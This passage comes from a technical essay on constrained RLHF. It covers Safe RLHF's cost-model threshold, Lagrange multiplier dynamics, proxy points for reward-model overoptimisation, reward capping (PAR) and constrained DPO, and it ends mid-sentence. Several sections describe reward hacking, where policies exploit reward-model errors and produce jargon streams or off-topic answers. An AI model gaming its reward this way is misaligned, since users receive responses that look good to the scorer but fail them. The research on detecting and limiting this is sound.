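The designers of a gridworld decide what a point of damage means, but a language model's harmlessness score has no natural unit or zero. In *Safe RLHF* (2023, published at ICLR 2024), Dai, Pan and colleagues at Peking University asked people which responses were safe, then trained a cost model to put the boundary between safe and unsafe responses at zero. They then trained a language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average cost below a threshold. They describe the method as the first to combine RLHF with safe reinforcement learning, which trains agents under limits on cost.

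### Separate labels for help and harm

In ordinary RLHF, annotators say which of two responses is better overall. If the user has asked how to become a serial killer, the annotator must weigh a thorough answer against a safe refusal. Dai and colleagues split the task into two stages. Annotators first checked each question-answer pair against 14 categories of harm, such as hate speech, privacy violation and self-harm, and marked it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked the responses to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, so the thorough answer about serial killers ranks first for helpfulness and last for harmlessness.

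Annotators agreed with each other more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately. Their agreement rate was 69.00 per cent on helpfulness and 66.53 per cent on safety, compared with 61.65 per cent when they gave a single overall preference.

The same group released a dataset built this way, which *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes in more detail. Annotators had to rank every safe response above every unsafe one, so the rankings could not contradict the labels. The threshold is learned from the safety labels, which were more reliable than the harmlessness rankings. In the larger version of the dataset, with about 334,000 labelled pairs, annotators agreed on the safety label 81.68 per cent of the time but on the harmlessness ranking only 60.91 per cent.

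The learned threshold still reflects the judgement of a particular group. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their 70 or so annotators had similar cultural backgrounds. One of the 14 harm categories is "controversial topics, politics", so an answer about a political dispute could count as unsafe even if many users would want it.

### How the cost model gets its zero

For a pair of responses, let y_w be the more harmful and y_l the less harmful. The usual ranking loss for a cost model C is

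−log σ(C(y_w) − C(y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

This loss depends only on the difference between the two costs. Adding 10 to every cost would leave it unchanged, so a cost model trained on rankings alone can tell which response is worse but not whether either is acceptable. Dai and colleagues added a classification term:

−log σ(s_w · C(y_w)) − log σ(s_l · C(y_l))

Here s is +1 for a response that annotators labelled harmful and −1 for one they labelled safe. A harmful response adds 0.13 to the loss if its cost is 2, but 2.13 if its cost is −2. Training therefore pushes the costs of harmful responses above zero and those of safe responses below it.

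Dai and colleagues justify the term by treating each label as a comparison with an imagined response exactly on the boundary, where the cost is zero. On this reading, σ(C) estimates the probability that a response is harmful. A cost of 0 corresponds to 50 per cent and a cost of −3 to about 5 per cent.

The first-round cost model put 95.62 per cent of test responses on the correct side of zero. The figure was 84.54 per cent in the second round and 85.88 per cent in the third, so about one response in seven was on the wrong side. The later data included prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful answers, and responses to those prompts may have been harder to classify.

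Some independent evidence also supports zero as the boundary between safe and unsafe responses. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, built a successor to the BeaverTails dataset, with 265,000 question-answer pairs, 19 harm categories and three levels of severity. They asked people to grade the safety of responses, counting grades of 3 or lower as unsafe, and found that the cost model's score crossed zero on average between grades 3 and 4, although individual scores varied around the trend.

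The rankings still help when the classification term is present. In an experiment with the BeaverTails data, Ji and colleagues replaced the cost model with 14 classifiers, one for each category of harm. GPT-4 judged the resulting models against Alpaca-7B, the starting model for training. Using the highest of the 14 probabilities as the cost gave a win rate of 64.50 per cent for harmlessness, and using their mean gave 59.07 per cent, compared with 82.57 per cent for the original cost model. A likely reason is that a classifier gives a terrible answer and a bad one almost the same score, so the policy gains little by replacing the first with the second.

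### From every response to the average

Dai and colleagues started from a strict goal, which was to maximise the average reward subject to C(y, x) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and every response y. They considered this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they replaced it with a constraint on the average:

E[C(y, x)] + d ≤ 0

The highest average cost allowed is −d, so raising d tightens the constraint. As in the lock example, a policy can meet a constraint on the average and still give some harmful answers. A positive d provides a margin against this. The conference slides, *Safe RLHF* (2024), describe d as a parameter "to overshoot the constraint".

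The appendix to the paper gives the settings for three rounds of training, which produced the models Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3:

| Setting | Beaver-v1 | Beaver-v2 | Beaver-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Highest average cost allowed | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Starting value of λ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Step size for λ | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Weight on the original Alpaca training data | 8 | 2 | 1 |
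| Training epochs | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Reference policy | Alpaca-7B | Beaver-v1 | Beaver-v2 |

Human labels determine where zero is, but not the margin of 3, which the appendix lists with the learning rates and other training settings. The margin is also hard to interpret. A single response with a cost of −3 has about a 5 per cent chance of being harmful, but an average cost of −3 does not mean that 5 per cent of responses are harmful. The average would also be −3 if 90 per cent of responses had a cost of −4 and 10 per cent had a cost of 6.

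A value of −3 also may not mean the same thing in the second and third rounds, because each round had its own cost model. From the second round on, the cost model's training loss included a small penalty on large scores, which would tend to pull costs towards zero and make a given margin harder to reach.

### The training loop

Safe RLHF adjusts λ while it trains the policy, an approach called primal-dual training. Each cycle has four steps:

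1. The policy answers a batch of prompts, and the reward and cost models score the answers.
2. The algorithm updates a moving average of the cost and adds d. A positive result means that the policy is violating the constraint.
3. It raises λ if the result is positive and lowers λ if it is negative.
4. PPO adjusts the policy to increase the combined reward R − λC, minus a KL penalty.

The rule for λ is

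ln λ_new = ln λ + α · λ · (average cost + d)

where α is the step size. Suppose d is 3, α is 0.04 and λ is 1. If the average cost is −1, the constraint is violated by 2 and λ rises to 1.08. If the average cost is −4, λ falls to 0.96. Working with the logarithm keeps λ positive, so a slack constraint makes λ shrink towards zero without ever reaching it.

The algorithm also divides the combined training signal by 1 + λ, so that a large λ doesn't produce very large updates. Half of the KL penalty goes into the reward and half into the cost, which means that λ multiplies the second half. The policy is in effect maximising

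R − λC − (β/2)(1 + λ) · KL

The weight on the KL penalty is β when λ is 1, as in the standard problem, and 5β when λ is 9. A higher λ therefore penalizes harm more heavily and also holds the policy closer to the reference policy.

### What three rounds achieved

Training started from a reproduction of Alpaca-7B, Meta's LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on 52,000 examples of following instructions. Annotators labelled 53.08 per cent of its responses to the evaluation prompts as harmful, compared with 2.45 per cent for Beaver-v3. This is stronger evidence than a lower average cost would be, because people made the judgement directly and training had not optimised against them.

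People and GPT-4 also compared the models in pairs. Dai and colleagues converted the results to Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. These are Beaver-v3's gains over Alpaca-7B:

| Judge | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +244.91 | +268.31 |
| Humans | +363.86 | +237.98 |

On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 245 points means winning about 80 per cent of comparisons, and a lead of 364 points means winning about 89 per cent.

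Both scores rose, but gains over the starting model don't show how much the threshold reduced helpfulness. Alpaca-7B had never been through RLHF, and training on helpfulness rankings would probably have improved it with or without a constraint.

Each round also used new preference data and new reward and cost models, so the constraint was not the only thing that changed. From the second round, researchers red-teamed the current model, looking for prompts that made it misbehave, and added the successful prompts to the training data. One such prompt asked for the ideal murder weapon. Beaver-v1 declined to answer, discussed knives and guns anyway, and then declined again. Beaver-v3 refused without suggesting any particular weapon. The improvement could come from the new prompts, the tighter threshold or both.

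Resetting the reference policy also matters because it let the policy move further from Alpaca-7B in each round without being penalized for the whole distance. Beaver-v2's KL penalty, for example, measured its distance from Beaver-v1. The weight on the original Alpaca data fell from 8 to 1 over the same period, which let the policy change more to improve both rewards.

The third round is the most informative about the threshold because d stayed at 3. Responses moved towards higher reward while most remained harmless, and Dai and colleagues say the model was already safe enough for training to concentrate on helpfulness. A threshold should work this way, since λ falls once the policy meets it. But the third round also had an extra epoch, new data and half the weight on the Alpaca examples, which may have contributed to the change.

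A comparison in the *PKU-SafeRLHF* paper comes closer to testing the method against ordinary RLHF. Ji and colleagues trained three Alpaca models with Safe RLHF on separate preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness, and with ordinary RLHF on a single overall preference. For the version based on Llama 2, Safe RLHF had a win rate over the original model of 87.4 per cent for helpfulness and 94.0 per cent for harmlessness, compared with 84.3 and 88.6 per cent for ordinary RLHF. However, the single preference included safety, so the ordinary RLHF model doesn't show how helpful a model would be without a safety requirement. The comparison also changed both the labels and the training method, so it can't isolate the effect of either.

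### Seven fixed weights

Dai and colleagues tested the threshold more directly by training models on R − νC with the weight ν fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. GPT-4 compared each model with Alpaca-7B. Weights of 0.5 or less favoured helpfulness and reduced harmlessness, and weights of 5 or more did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but Dai and colleagues report that Safe RLHF still did better. The results for the low weights confirm that the two goals conflicted, so a tight enough threshold must have reduced helpfulness somewhat.

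In theory, a threshold shouldn't beat the best fixed weight, because every binding threshold on an average has a matching weight with the same optimal policy. The matching weight may have fallen between two of the seven that the researchers tried. That would explain a model with a different balance of the two rewards. But if every model were exactly optimal under the same KL penalty, it would not explain a model that beat those trained with the neighbouring weights on both rewards.

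The KL penalty may be part of the explanation. In Safe RLHF, the penalty's weight grows with λ. If the fixed-weight runs used the ordinary penalty, the two methods optimized different objectives. At a weight of 10 on the cost, Safe RLHF's KL penalty would be 5.5 times as large, so the fixed-weight model could move much further from Alpaca-7B to lower its cost score. That would give it more room to exploit errors in the cost model.

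How λ changes during training may also matter, because PPO doesn't reliably find the exact optimum. A policy trained first with a high λ and then with a lower one may differ from a policy trained with either weight alone. Also, neither method optimised for GPT-4's verdicts, so a policy could win more comparisons without having a better combination of reward and cost.

A cleaner test would fix the weight at the value where λ settled and keep the KL penalty and every other setting the same. If the resulting model matched Safe RLHF, the method's advantage would be that it finds a good weight without a search. That would still be useful, since seven training runs take much more compute than one, but the developer would have to choose d instead of the weight.

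### Why the multiplier oscillates

Adjusting λ during training can make it swing above and below the right value. While the policy's average cost is above the threshold, λ keeps rising, even if the cost is already falling quickly. When the cost reaches the threshold, λ is higher than it needs to be, so the policy continues to become more cautious. λ then falls for as long as the cost is below the threshold, and ends up too low. Using a moving average of the cost makes λ respond even later, because the average includes costs from earlier versions of the policy.

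Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with two actions. The risky one has a reward of 1 and the safe one 0, and the constraint allows the risky action at most 30 per cent of the time. The reference policy already takes it 30 per cent of the time, so the solution is the reference policy itself, with λ = 1. But the KL penalty is weak (β = 0.05), which makes the best policy very sensitive to λ. At λ = 0.9 it takes the risky action 76 per cent of the time, and at λ = 1.1 only 5 per cent. In their simulation, ordinary primal-dual training with large steps never settled.

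The simplest example has two numbers, x and y, where x is adjusted to increase the product xy and y to decrease it. The solution is x = y = 0. If both are updated at the same time with step size α, their distance from the solution grows by a factor of √(1 + α²) at every step, so they spiral outwards. The usual theory for such methods guarantees only that an average over all the steps approaches the solution, which is little help to developers because they deploy the model from the end of training.

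The proposed remedy is optimistic primal-dual training. Before each real update, the algorithm predicts the next policy and the next λ. It then updates the policy using the predicted λ, and λ using the predicted policy. Each update therefore accounts for the other's expected change, which damps the swings.

Li and colleagues prove that the last iterate of this version converges if the policy can be any probability distribution. The proof assumes bounded rewards, a reference policy that gives every response some probability, and some policy that exceeds the threshold by a margin. They measure the error by combining the policy's KL divergence from the optimum with the squared error in λ, and their upper bound on it shrinks by a constant factor at each step. For a neural network, they prove convergence only to a neighbourhood of the solution. The size of that neighbourhood depends on how accurately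 each update is computed, which nobody knows in advance for a large model.

Another test of the idea used Alpaca-7B with the reward and cost models from Beaver-v1. It applied the correction only to λ, replacing the current constraint violation g_t with 2g_t − g_(t−1). If the violation falls from 2 to 1, the corrected value is 0, so λ stops rising before the policy has reached the threshold. The optimistic version met the safety constraint and kept a competitive reward, while ordinary primal-dual training ended with worse safety.

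However, the experiment was a stress test in which Li and colleagues chose large steps to make the ordinary method unstable. Their learning rate for the policy was about five times the one in Safe RLHF, and their step size for λ was 0.5 instead of 0.01 or 0.04. They also evaluated the models with the same reward and cost models they had used in training. The result is good evidence that the correction helps when training is unstable, but it doesn't show that the correction would have improved the original Beaver models.

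### Extending the method to images

Instability was a bigger problem in models that take images as well as text. *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen et al., 2025) found that the ordinary updates to λ could make a model collapse, and so set an upper limit on λ, called a budget bound. This limits the damage from an overshoot. But if the threshold needs a λ above the limit, training becomes an ordinary weighted sum with λ fixed at the limit, and the policy may never reach the threshold.

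They built a new dataset, BeaverTails-V, with separate preferences for helpfulness and safety and three levels of severity for harmful answers. Training the cost model took more data than training the reward model. With 5,000 preference pairs, the reward model was 82.2 per cent accurate, while the cost model ranked only 54.5 per cent of pairs correctly, barely better than chance. With 30,000 pairs, the cost model ranked 80.4 per cent correctly and put 89.7 per cent of responses on the correct side of the safety boundary.

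The paper's headline result is that safety improved by 34.2 per cent and helpfulness by 34.3 per cent. These seem to be relative increases in a win rate that starts at 50 per cent. Averaging the paper's results over five benchmarks, with GPT-4o as the judge, gives these win rates against each original model:

| Original model | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 67.6% | 75.3% |
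| Qwen2-VL-7B | 70.7% | 72.9% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 66.7% | 67.1% |

On the BeaverTails-V benchmark, LLaVA-1.5-7B had a safety win rate of 95.7 per cent when PPO optimised only safety, compared with 57.9 per cent under Safe RLHF-V. One would expect a gap because Safe RLHF-V stops optimising for safety once the model reaches a threshold, but one can't tell from a win rate whether that threshold was strict enough.

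Ji and colleagues also compared fixed and adjustable multipliers on Qwen2-VL-7B. With a fixed multiplier, the results depended heavily on its value, and extreme values sometimes produced gibberish. When the multiplier λ could adjust, both win rates ended at around 70 per cent whatever its starting value. This supports using primal-dual training in practice, since the developer doesn't need to guess the right weight.

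During training, λ rose quickly to its limit, stayed there while the model became safer, oscillated as the cost approached the threshold, and then fell to zero. At an exact optimum, a λ of zero would mean that the constraint was slack and did not lower the primary reward. Here it may mean only that the policy had stayed where the earlier penalties had pushed it. Continuing to train with λ at zero would help distinguish these cases, because a policy held back by the constraint should become more harmful again.

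## Proxy points: stopping a reward where it ceases to track quality

Safe RLHF puts its threshold where people stop calling a response harmful. A threshold can also mark the score above which a reward model no longer measures quality well, because the policy has started to exploit the reward model's mistakes. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples from models trained with PPO. When a user asked for slides about chip design in aerospace, one model produced a stream of technical words with almost no meaning. Another described Caribbean holidays at length when the user wanted to know how their price compared with that of a trip to Las Vegas.

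*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimisation as the range in which a higher reward-model score strictly lowers the true reward. The proxy point is the score at which that range begins. A developer who knows the proxy point can train the policy up to that score and stop.

### How quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, in place of people. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of the 100,000 response pairs that the gold model labelled. They then optimised a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and tracked the gold score. *Reward Model Ensembles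 Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the gold model in such experiments is usually much larger than the proxy because human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully.

The gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the proxy score went on rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fit the results:

best-of-n sampling:  gold score = d(α − βd)

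reinforcement learning:  gold score = d(α − β log d)

Best-of-n sampling generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Under this method, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting value at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Larger proxies and more preference data gave better gold scores and less overoptimisation. Policy size mattered less, since policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

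Ordinary noise in the reward model would not produce these curves. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions with the same variance. Each extra point of proxy score then brings half a point of quality on average. Average quality keeps rising with the score, so a ceiling on the score would only do harm. Gao and colleagues infer from the fall in the gold score that either the noise behaves differently or the proxy has some other fault.

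*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern of overoptimization in methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

### Proxy points in a small dialogue model

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) used the peak as a threshold in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line of everyday conversations from the DailyDialog dataset, using two rewards. The first, METEOR, compares the reply with the original line by matching words, synonyms and phrasing. The second, the intent reward, comes from a classifier that gives 1 if the reply has the same purpose as the original line, such as informing or asking a question, and 0 otherwise. An average intent score of 0.48 means that 48 per cent of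 replies match the original line's purpose.

The researchers used an evaluation score built from six other text metrics instead of human judgement. Half of the score measures word overlap with the original line, and the other half measures the variety and length of the replies. They say they chose these metrics so that quality would rise and then fall with both rewards, not to model human preferences. The experiments can therefore test whether a threshold makes good use of a peak, but they are not evidence that human ratings of these replies would peak at the same reward values.

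The simplest way to find a proxy point is to train on one reward, measure the evaluation score during training, and note the reward value at which it peaks. Moskovitz and colleagues did this for each of two rewards, with five runs per reward and no KL penalty. In both cases, the evaluation score rose and then fell.

The reward values at which quality peaks in separate runs are not necessarily the right pair of thresholds, because training on one reward also changes the other. Suppose quality is highest when rewards A and B are both 6, and falls with the square of each reward's distance from 6. If training on A leaves B unchanged, quality peaks at A = 6. But if B starts at zero and gains half a point for each point of A, quality peaks at A = 7.2, because between 6 and 7.2 the rise in B adds more quality than the excess in A removes. If A responds to B in the same way, quality in a run on B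 alone peaks at B = 7.2. A developer who set both thresholds at 7.2 would then overshoot the best value of 6 on both rewards.

The researchers therefore pooled the measurements from all ten runs and fitted a surface that predicts the evaluation score from the two rewards together. They ignored regions with little data, where a flexible surface could predict almost anything. The predicted maximum was at 0.48 for intent and 0.23 for METEOR, which differed from the peaks of the separate runs. No single run had to pass through that point. They evaluated each run 20 times by default, but with only 5 evaluations per run the surface kept its basic shape and its maximum stayed in the same region.

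A developer training on one reward could stop when quality peaks, but several rewards may pass their proxy points at different times, so no single stopping time would suit them all.

### Four ways to use the proxy points

Moskovitz and colleagues compared four ways of holding the rewards near their proxy points:

| Method | What it maximises | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-SAT | closeness to both proxy points, through a penalty on the squared distance from each | nothing further |
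| μ-PPO | closeness to the starting model | each reward at or above its proxy point |
| All-PPO | a weighted sum of the rewards | each reward at or below its proxy point, and a limit on the KL divergence |
| ξ-PPO | closeness to the starting model | each reward exactly at its proxy point |

In μ-PPO and ξ-PPO, both text rewards are secondary rewards, and the negative KL divergence is the primary reward. Each text reward has a target, so neither needs to be maximised. Many policies could average the target values of 0.48 and 0.23, and the KL term selects the one closest to the starting model. Without the thresholds, the best policy would be GPT-2 as it was before training.

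The idea comes from Gao and colleagues, who described KL divergence as a resource that training spends, but their results only weakly support it. In their experiments, adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but not the gold score, which widened the gap between them. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings. If it holds more widely, the proxy point depends on the training method as well as the reward model, and a point measured without a KL penalty may be wrong for a method that minimises KL divergence.

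The choice between a floor and an exact target also matters. By the same derivation as in the worked example, the exact solution for μ-PPO and ξ-PPO has the form

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(λ₁r₁(x, y) + λ₂r₂(x, y)).

When the thresholds are floors, neither multiplier can be negative. If a reward rises past its floor, its multiplier drops to zero, and the method does nothing to bring the reward back down.

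The harmless question from the worked example, whose answers scored (2, 2), (1, 1) and (0, −2), shows how this happens. Suppose the floors are 1.58 for helpfulness and 1.2 for harmlessness. Among policies that average 1.58 for helpfulness, the one closest to the reference policy averages 1.40 for harmlessness, because the two scores tend to rise together. If the floors were exact targets, the multiplier on harmlessness would become negative. The policy would then give the insulting answer 19 per cent of the time instead of 9 per cent, which would lower its average harmlessness to 1.2.

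An exact target is therefore a bad choice for a safety score that the developer trusts. It makes sense only when scores above the target indicate worse responses, as they do beyond a proxy point. A floor keeps the score from falling too low but does not prevent overoptimisation, which the SITAlign paper leaves as an open question.

### Moving the thresholds

ξ-PPO and μ-PPO had the best evaluation scores, and ξ-PPO was slightly ahead at the end of training. The comparison with ordinary PPO was reasonably fair, because the researchers chose PPO's reward weights from ten trial runs, the same number that they used to find the proxy points. In μ-PPO, the intent score kept rising past its proxy point, which may explain why it finished slightly behind.

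All-PPO stayed below its ceilings but did worse. It maximises the same rewards that its constraints cap, so the multipliers and rewards oscillated more than in the other methods. ξ-PPO was also more stable than ordinary PPO when training ran three times as long as usual, although one of its three runs became unstable after about twice the usual length.

The researchers then moved ξ-PPO's thresholds by 10 per cent in each direction, to about 0.43 and 0.21 or about 0.53 and 0.25. The lower thresholds gave faster progress at first, because the policy reached them sooner and could start reducing its KL divergence, but the evaluation score levelled off at a lower value. The higher thresholds led to overoptimisation. Thresholds from the fitted surface also worked better than those from the two separate peaks, as the example with rewards A and B suggests.

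The training rule helps explain what went wrong with the higher thresholds. To keep the multipliers from growing too large, Moskovitz and colleagues squeezed each into a fixed range with a maximum of 1. The weight on staying close to the starting model was 2 minus the sum of the two squeezed multipliers. When both thresholds are hard to reach, both multipliers approach 1 and this weight approaches zero, so the method does little except push both rewards up.

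As in the earlier cases, tightening the thresholds lowers the best attainable value of the objective, here closeness to the starting model. But quality is not part of that objective, and it rises with the thresholds before it falls. A developer therefore needs a measure of quality separate from the rewards and the KL divergence to find the best thresholds.

The sample replies show how rough that measure was. In one conversation, someone says they really wanted to get into New York University but were rejected. The original reply was "I am really sorry to hear that." ξ-PPO wrote "What did you do?" (evaluation score 0.65) and ordinary PPO suggested that the speaker was hiding something (0.62), though few people would consider either a good reply.

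### Searching for thresholds during training

Ten runs to find two thresholds would be expensive with a large model. Moskovitz and colleagues therefore tried adjusting the thresholds within a single run, using Nelder–Mead search, which needs only a measurement of quality at each point it tries. With two rewards, it works as follows:

1. Choose three pairs of thresholds near the starting model's own scores.
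2. Train with ξ-PPO towards each pair, and measure the evaluation score on arrival.
3. Replace the worst pair with its mirror image on the other side of the midpoint between the other two, and adjust the distance according to the result.
4. Repeat, and keep the best pair found.

Starting near the model's own scores matters because a random pair might combine a very high METEOR score with a very low intent score, a combination no policy could achieve. The researchers also limited each attempt to an eighth of the total training steps, so most of the run wouldn't go to an impossible pair.

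The search did well with 256,000 training steps, while the other methods used about 1.4 million, including their ten preliminary runs. It sometimes settled on a local peak instead of the best one, and it could miss a good region that the policy passed through between two measurements. Moskovitz and colleagues also warn that the range of attainable pairs was small, so one of the first three pairs might already have been fairly good.

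With BLEU, a word-overlap metric, as a third reward, the search again beat ordinary PPO in one-third as many steps. However, BLEU was also one of the six metrics in the evaluation score. If that score stayed the same for this experiment, the policy was trained on one of the metrics used to evaluate it, so the result is a weaker check on overoptimisation.

### A learned reward model

Scoring GPT-2's replies by word overlap differs greatly from ordinary RLHF. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the approach on Alpaca-7B with a learned reward model. They trained a gold model based on Llama3-8B on 57,000 preference pairs and used it to relabel 30,000 examples. They then trained proxies with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters on those examples. They looked for the proxy point by experiment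 and constrained the proxy reward to stay below it.

The constraint kept the proxy reward near the threshold, as intended, but the gold reward kept changing. The same proxy score could therefore correspond to different levels of quality at different times in training. Dai, Chen and colleagues conclude that the proxy score alone may not be enough to set a threshold.

They attribute much of the problem to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. They paired responses from RLHF training with responses from the original model, and checked how often the proxy and gold models preferred the same one. The two models agreed on 75.91 per cent of pairs when the responses resembled the training data, but on only 58.10 per cent when they didn't. A high score is therefore better evidence of quality when the response resembles the training data, but a ceiling on the average score doesn't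 take this difference into account.

Their own method checks each token, the word or part of a word the policy generates next, against the reward model's training data. If the data would not support that token, the method gives it the lowest possible value. In their experiments, the gold reward then kept rising with all three proxies.

This criticism is useful but not decisive. In theory, only one policy meets a given target with the smallest KL divergence, so quality should also settle once training has found that policy. The continuing change in quality may mean that training had not settled, and the researchers report instability in this baseline. They were also comparing the baseline with their own method, and they again measured quality with a gold model instead of human judgments.

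### Ceilings and rewards that level off

A simpler approach is to cap the reward, so that scores above the cap earn nothing extra. Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B on roughly 33,000 examples, in one version with a cap of 5. They measured the win rate by having DeepSeek-V3 compare the trained model's responses with the starting model's. Lowering the cap reduced the reward-model score but improved the win rate, as did raising the weight on the KL penalty from 0.01 to 0.1.

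This ceiling applies to each response, while the constraints in ξ-PPO and μ-PPO apply to averages. A policy can't make up for a poor response with an extremely high score on another, because points above the ceiling don't count. If two responses to the same prompt both score above the ceiling, the exact solution keeps their relative probabilities from the reference policy, because only the KL penalty still affects the choice between them.

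The developer still has to choose the ceiling. Fu and colleagues replaced it with a reward that levels off gradually:

reward = σ(r − r_ref)

Here r is the response's score, r_ref is the score of a response from the reference policy, and σ is the same function as in the Safe RLHF cost model. The result estimates the probability that the new response would be preferred to the reference response under the reward model. If the two scores are equal, the reward is 0.50. A lead of 1 point raises it to 0.73, but increasing the lead from 3 points to 4 adds only 0.03. The method is called Preference as Reward, or PAR.

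The experiments also gave a rough proxy point on this scale. The estimated probability tracked the judge's verdicts at first, but the relationship weakened above about 0.8, which corresponds to a lead of about 1.4 points. PAR continues to reward higher scores beyond that point. At 0.8, a small increase in the score still earns 64 per cent as much as at the start, so PAR slows overoptimisation but doesn't set a firm limit.

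These are the results after one pass through the training data. The first column is the win rate against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for response length. MT-Bench scores are out of 10.

| Reward used in training | Win rate | Average length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0% | 899 | 4.56 |
| Original score, no limit | 0.1% | 2,008 | 1.93 |
| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of its running average | 0.0% | 3,096 | 1.26 |
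| Logarithm of a similar σ function | 47.6% | 1,556 | 4.82 |
| Score rescaled between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 | 5.06 |

Clipping probably failed because its ceiling depended on a running average, which rose with the policy's scores. Rescaling also uses moving limits, but each extra point adds less reward as the range of scores widens. The logarithmic version has a ceiling but no floor, so a bad response can still produce an extremely large negative reward. Safe RLHF's penalty on large scores during reward-model training didn't prevent the failure in this test either, and the final win rate was 0.0 per cent.

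The gap between PAR and the original score exaggerates the benefit of capping, because the main comparison used a KL weight of only 0.005. A developer with an uncapped reward could have raised that weight and avoided some of the damage. Comparing PAR with rescaling is more informative. The two methods were close after one pass, but during a second pass the win rate fell with rescaling and held up with PAR.

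### Whether capping helps larger models

Capping has helped some larger models, mainly by preventing training from failing. Fu and colleagues compared PAR with the original reward on four models, using a different dataset and GPT-5-nano as the judge. With PPO and the original reward, Gemma2-9B's win rate fell to zero. Llama3.1-8B also collapsed with the original reward, but PAR kept its win rate above 60 per cent. Qwen3-4B never collapsed, and PAR made little difference to it.

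Two of the researchers checked 200 comparisons from the PAR runs on Gemma2-2B by hand. They preferred the trained model's responses in 70.0 and 71.5 per cent of cases, close to GPT-5-nano's 68.5 per cent. The similar rates support using the automatic judge, although people outside the project would have provided a more independent check.

Overoptimisation doesn't explain all of these failures. In the two larger models that collapsed, the reward-model score rose while the win rate fell, but then it fell sharply too. A policy still exploiting the reward model would have kept its score high. PPO also trains a second network, the critic, to predict future rewards, and very large rewards make this harder. Under GRPO, which has no critic, PAR generally made less difference. On Llama3.1-8B, the original reward's win rate fell from about 68 to 52 per cent, while PAR finished near 62 per cent. On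 Qwen3-4B, the original reward did slightly better, with about 84 per cent against PAR's 81.

PAR also had only a limited effect on a model's quality at its best point in training, so a developer who could measure quality often enough to stop there would gain little from it. Its main advantage is that quality stays high for longer, which makes the exact stopping time less important. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on preference pairs without a reward model, did better than PAR in some tests, scoring about 74 per cent on Llama3.1-8B, for example.

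None of these experiments used a policy larger than 9 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller one, so a larger policy alone may not remove the need for a cap. Their results with larger reward models and more preference data suggest that a better reward model would make the cap less important.

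## Constrained preference optimisation: solving for the multiplier from fixed data

Safe RLHF adjusts λ while it trains the policy, and the experiments with proxy points needed preliminary runs or a search during training. In the worked example, finding λ required no training, only the reference policy's probabilities and the two scores for each answer. Some methods similarly find λ for a language model from a fixed set of responses, form the combined reward r₁ + λr₂, and train the model on it once, without reinforcement learning.

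### Direct preference optimisation

The training step is usually direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. It starts from the formula for the optimal policy and solves it for the reward. If π is the best policy for a reward r, then

r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one response's reward from another's. Under the standard Bradley–Terry model of preferences, people prefer response y_w to y_l with probability σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)). Replacing each reward with its formula gives a loss that contains no reward model:

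−log σ( β log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

Suppose β is 0.1, and the new policy has made y_w three times as likely as before and y_l a third as likely. The implied reward for y_w is then 0.22 higher than for y_l, which corresponds to a 55 per cent chance that people prefer y_w. If people in the data prefer y_w more often than that, training widens the gap.

To add a threshold, the developer needs preferences that reflect r₁ + λr₂, but annotators have ranked the responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The developer can score both responses with the two reward models and generate an artificial label that favours y_w with probability σ(the difference in combined reward). DPO then works as usual, but the developer still has to find λ.

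### Computing λ before training

Huang and colleagues find λ with the dual function D(λ), which is the highest value that the Lagrangian can reach at a given λ. Thanks to the KL penalty, it has an exact formula:

D(λ) = β · E_x[ log E_y[ exp( (r₁ + λ(r₂ − b)) / β ) ] ], with y drawn from π_ref.

The curve is convex, and its slope at λ is the average harmlessness of π_λ minus the threshold b. The slope is negative when the policy falls short of the threshold and zero when it meets the threshold exactly. The right λ is therefore at the lowest point of the curve. If the slope is positive at λ = 0, the constraint is slack.

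In the three-answer example with a threshold of 1, D falls from 1.31 at λ = 0 to 0.63 at λ = 0.77, then rises to 0.89 at λ = 1.5. The lowest value, 0.63, is also the best objective value any policy can achieve under that threshold.

The formula is useful because the inner average is over responses from the reference policy, which the developer already has. The procedure is as follows:

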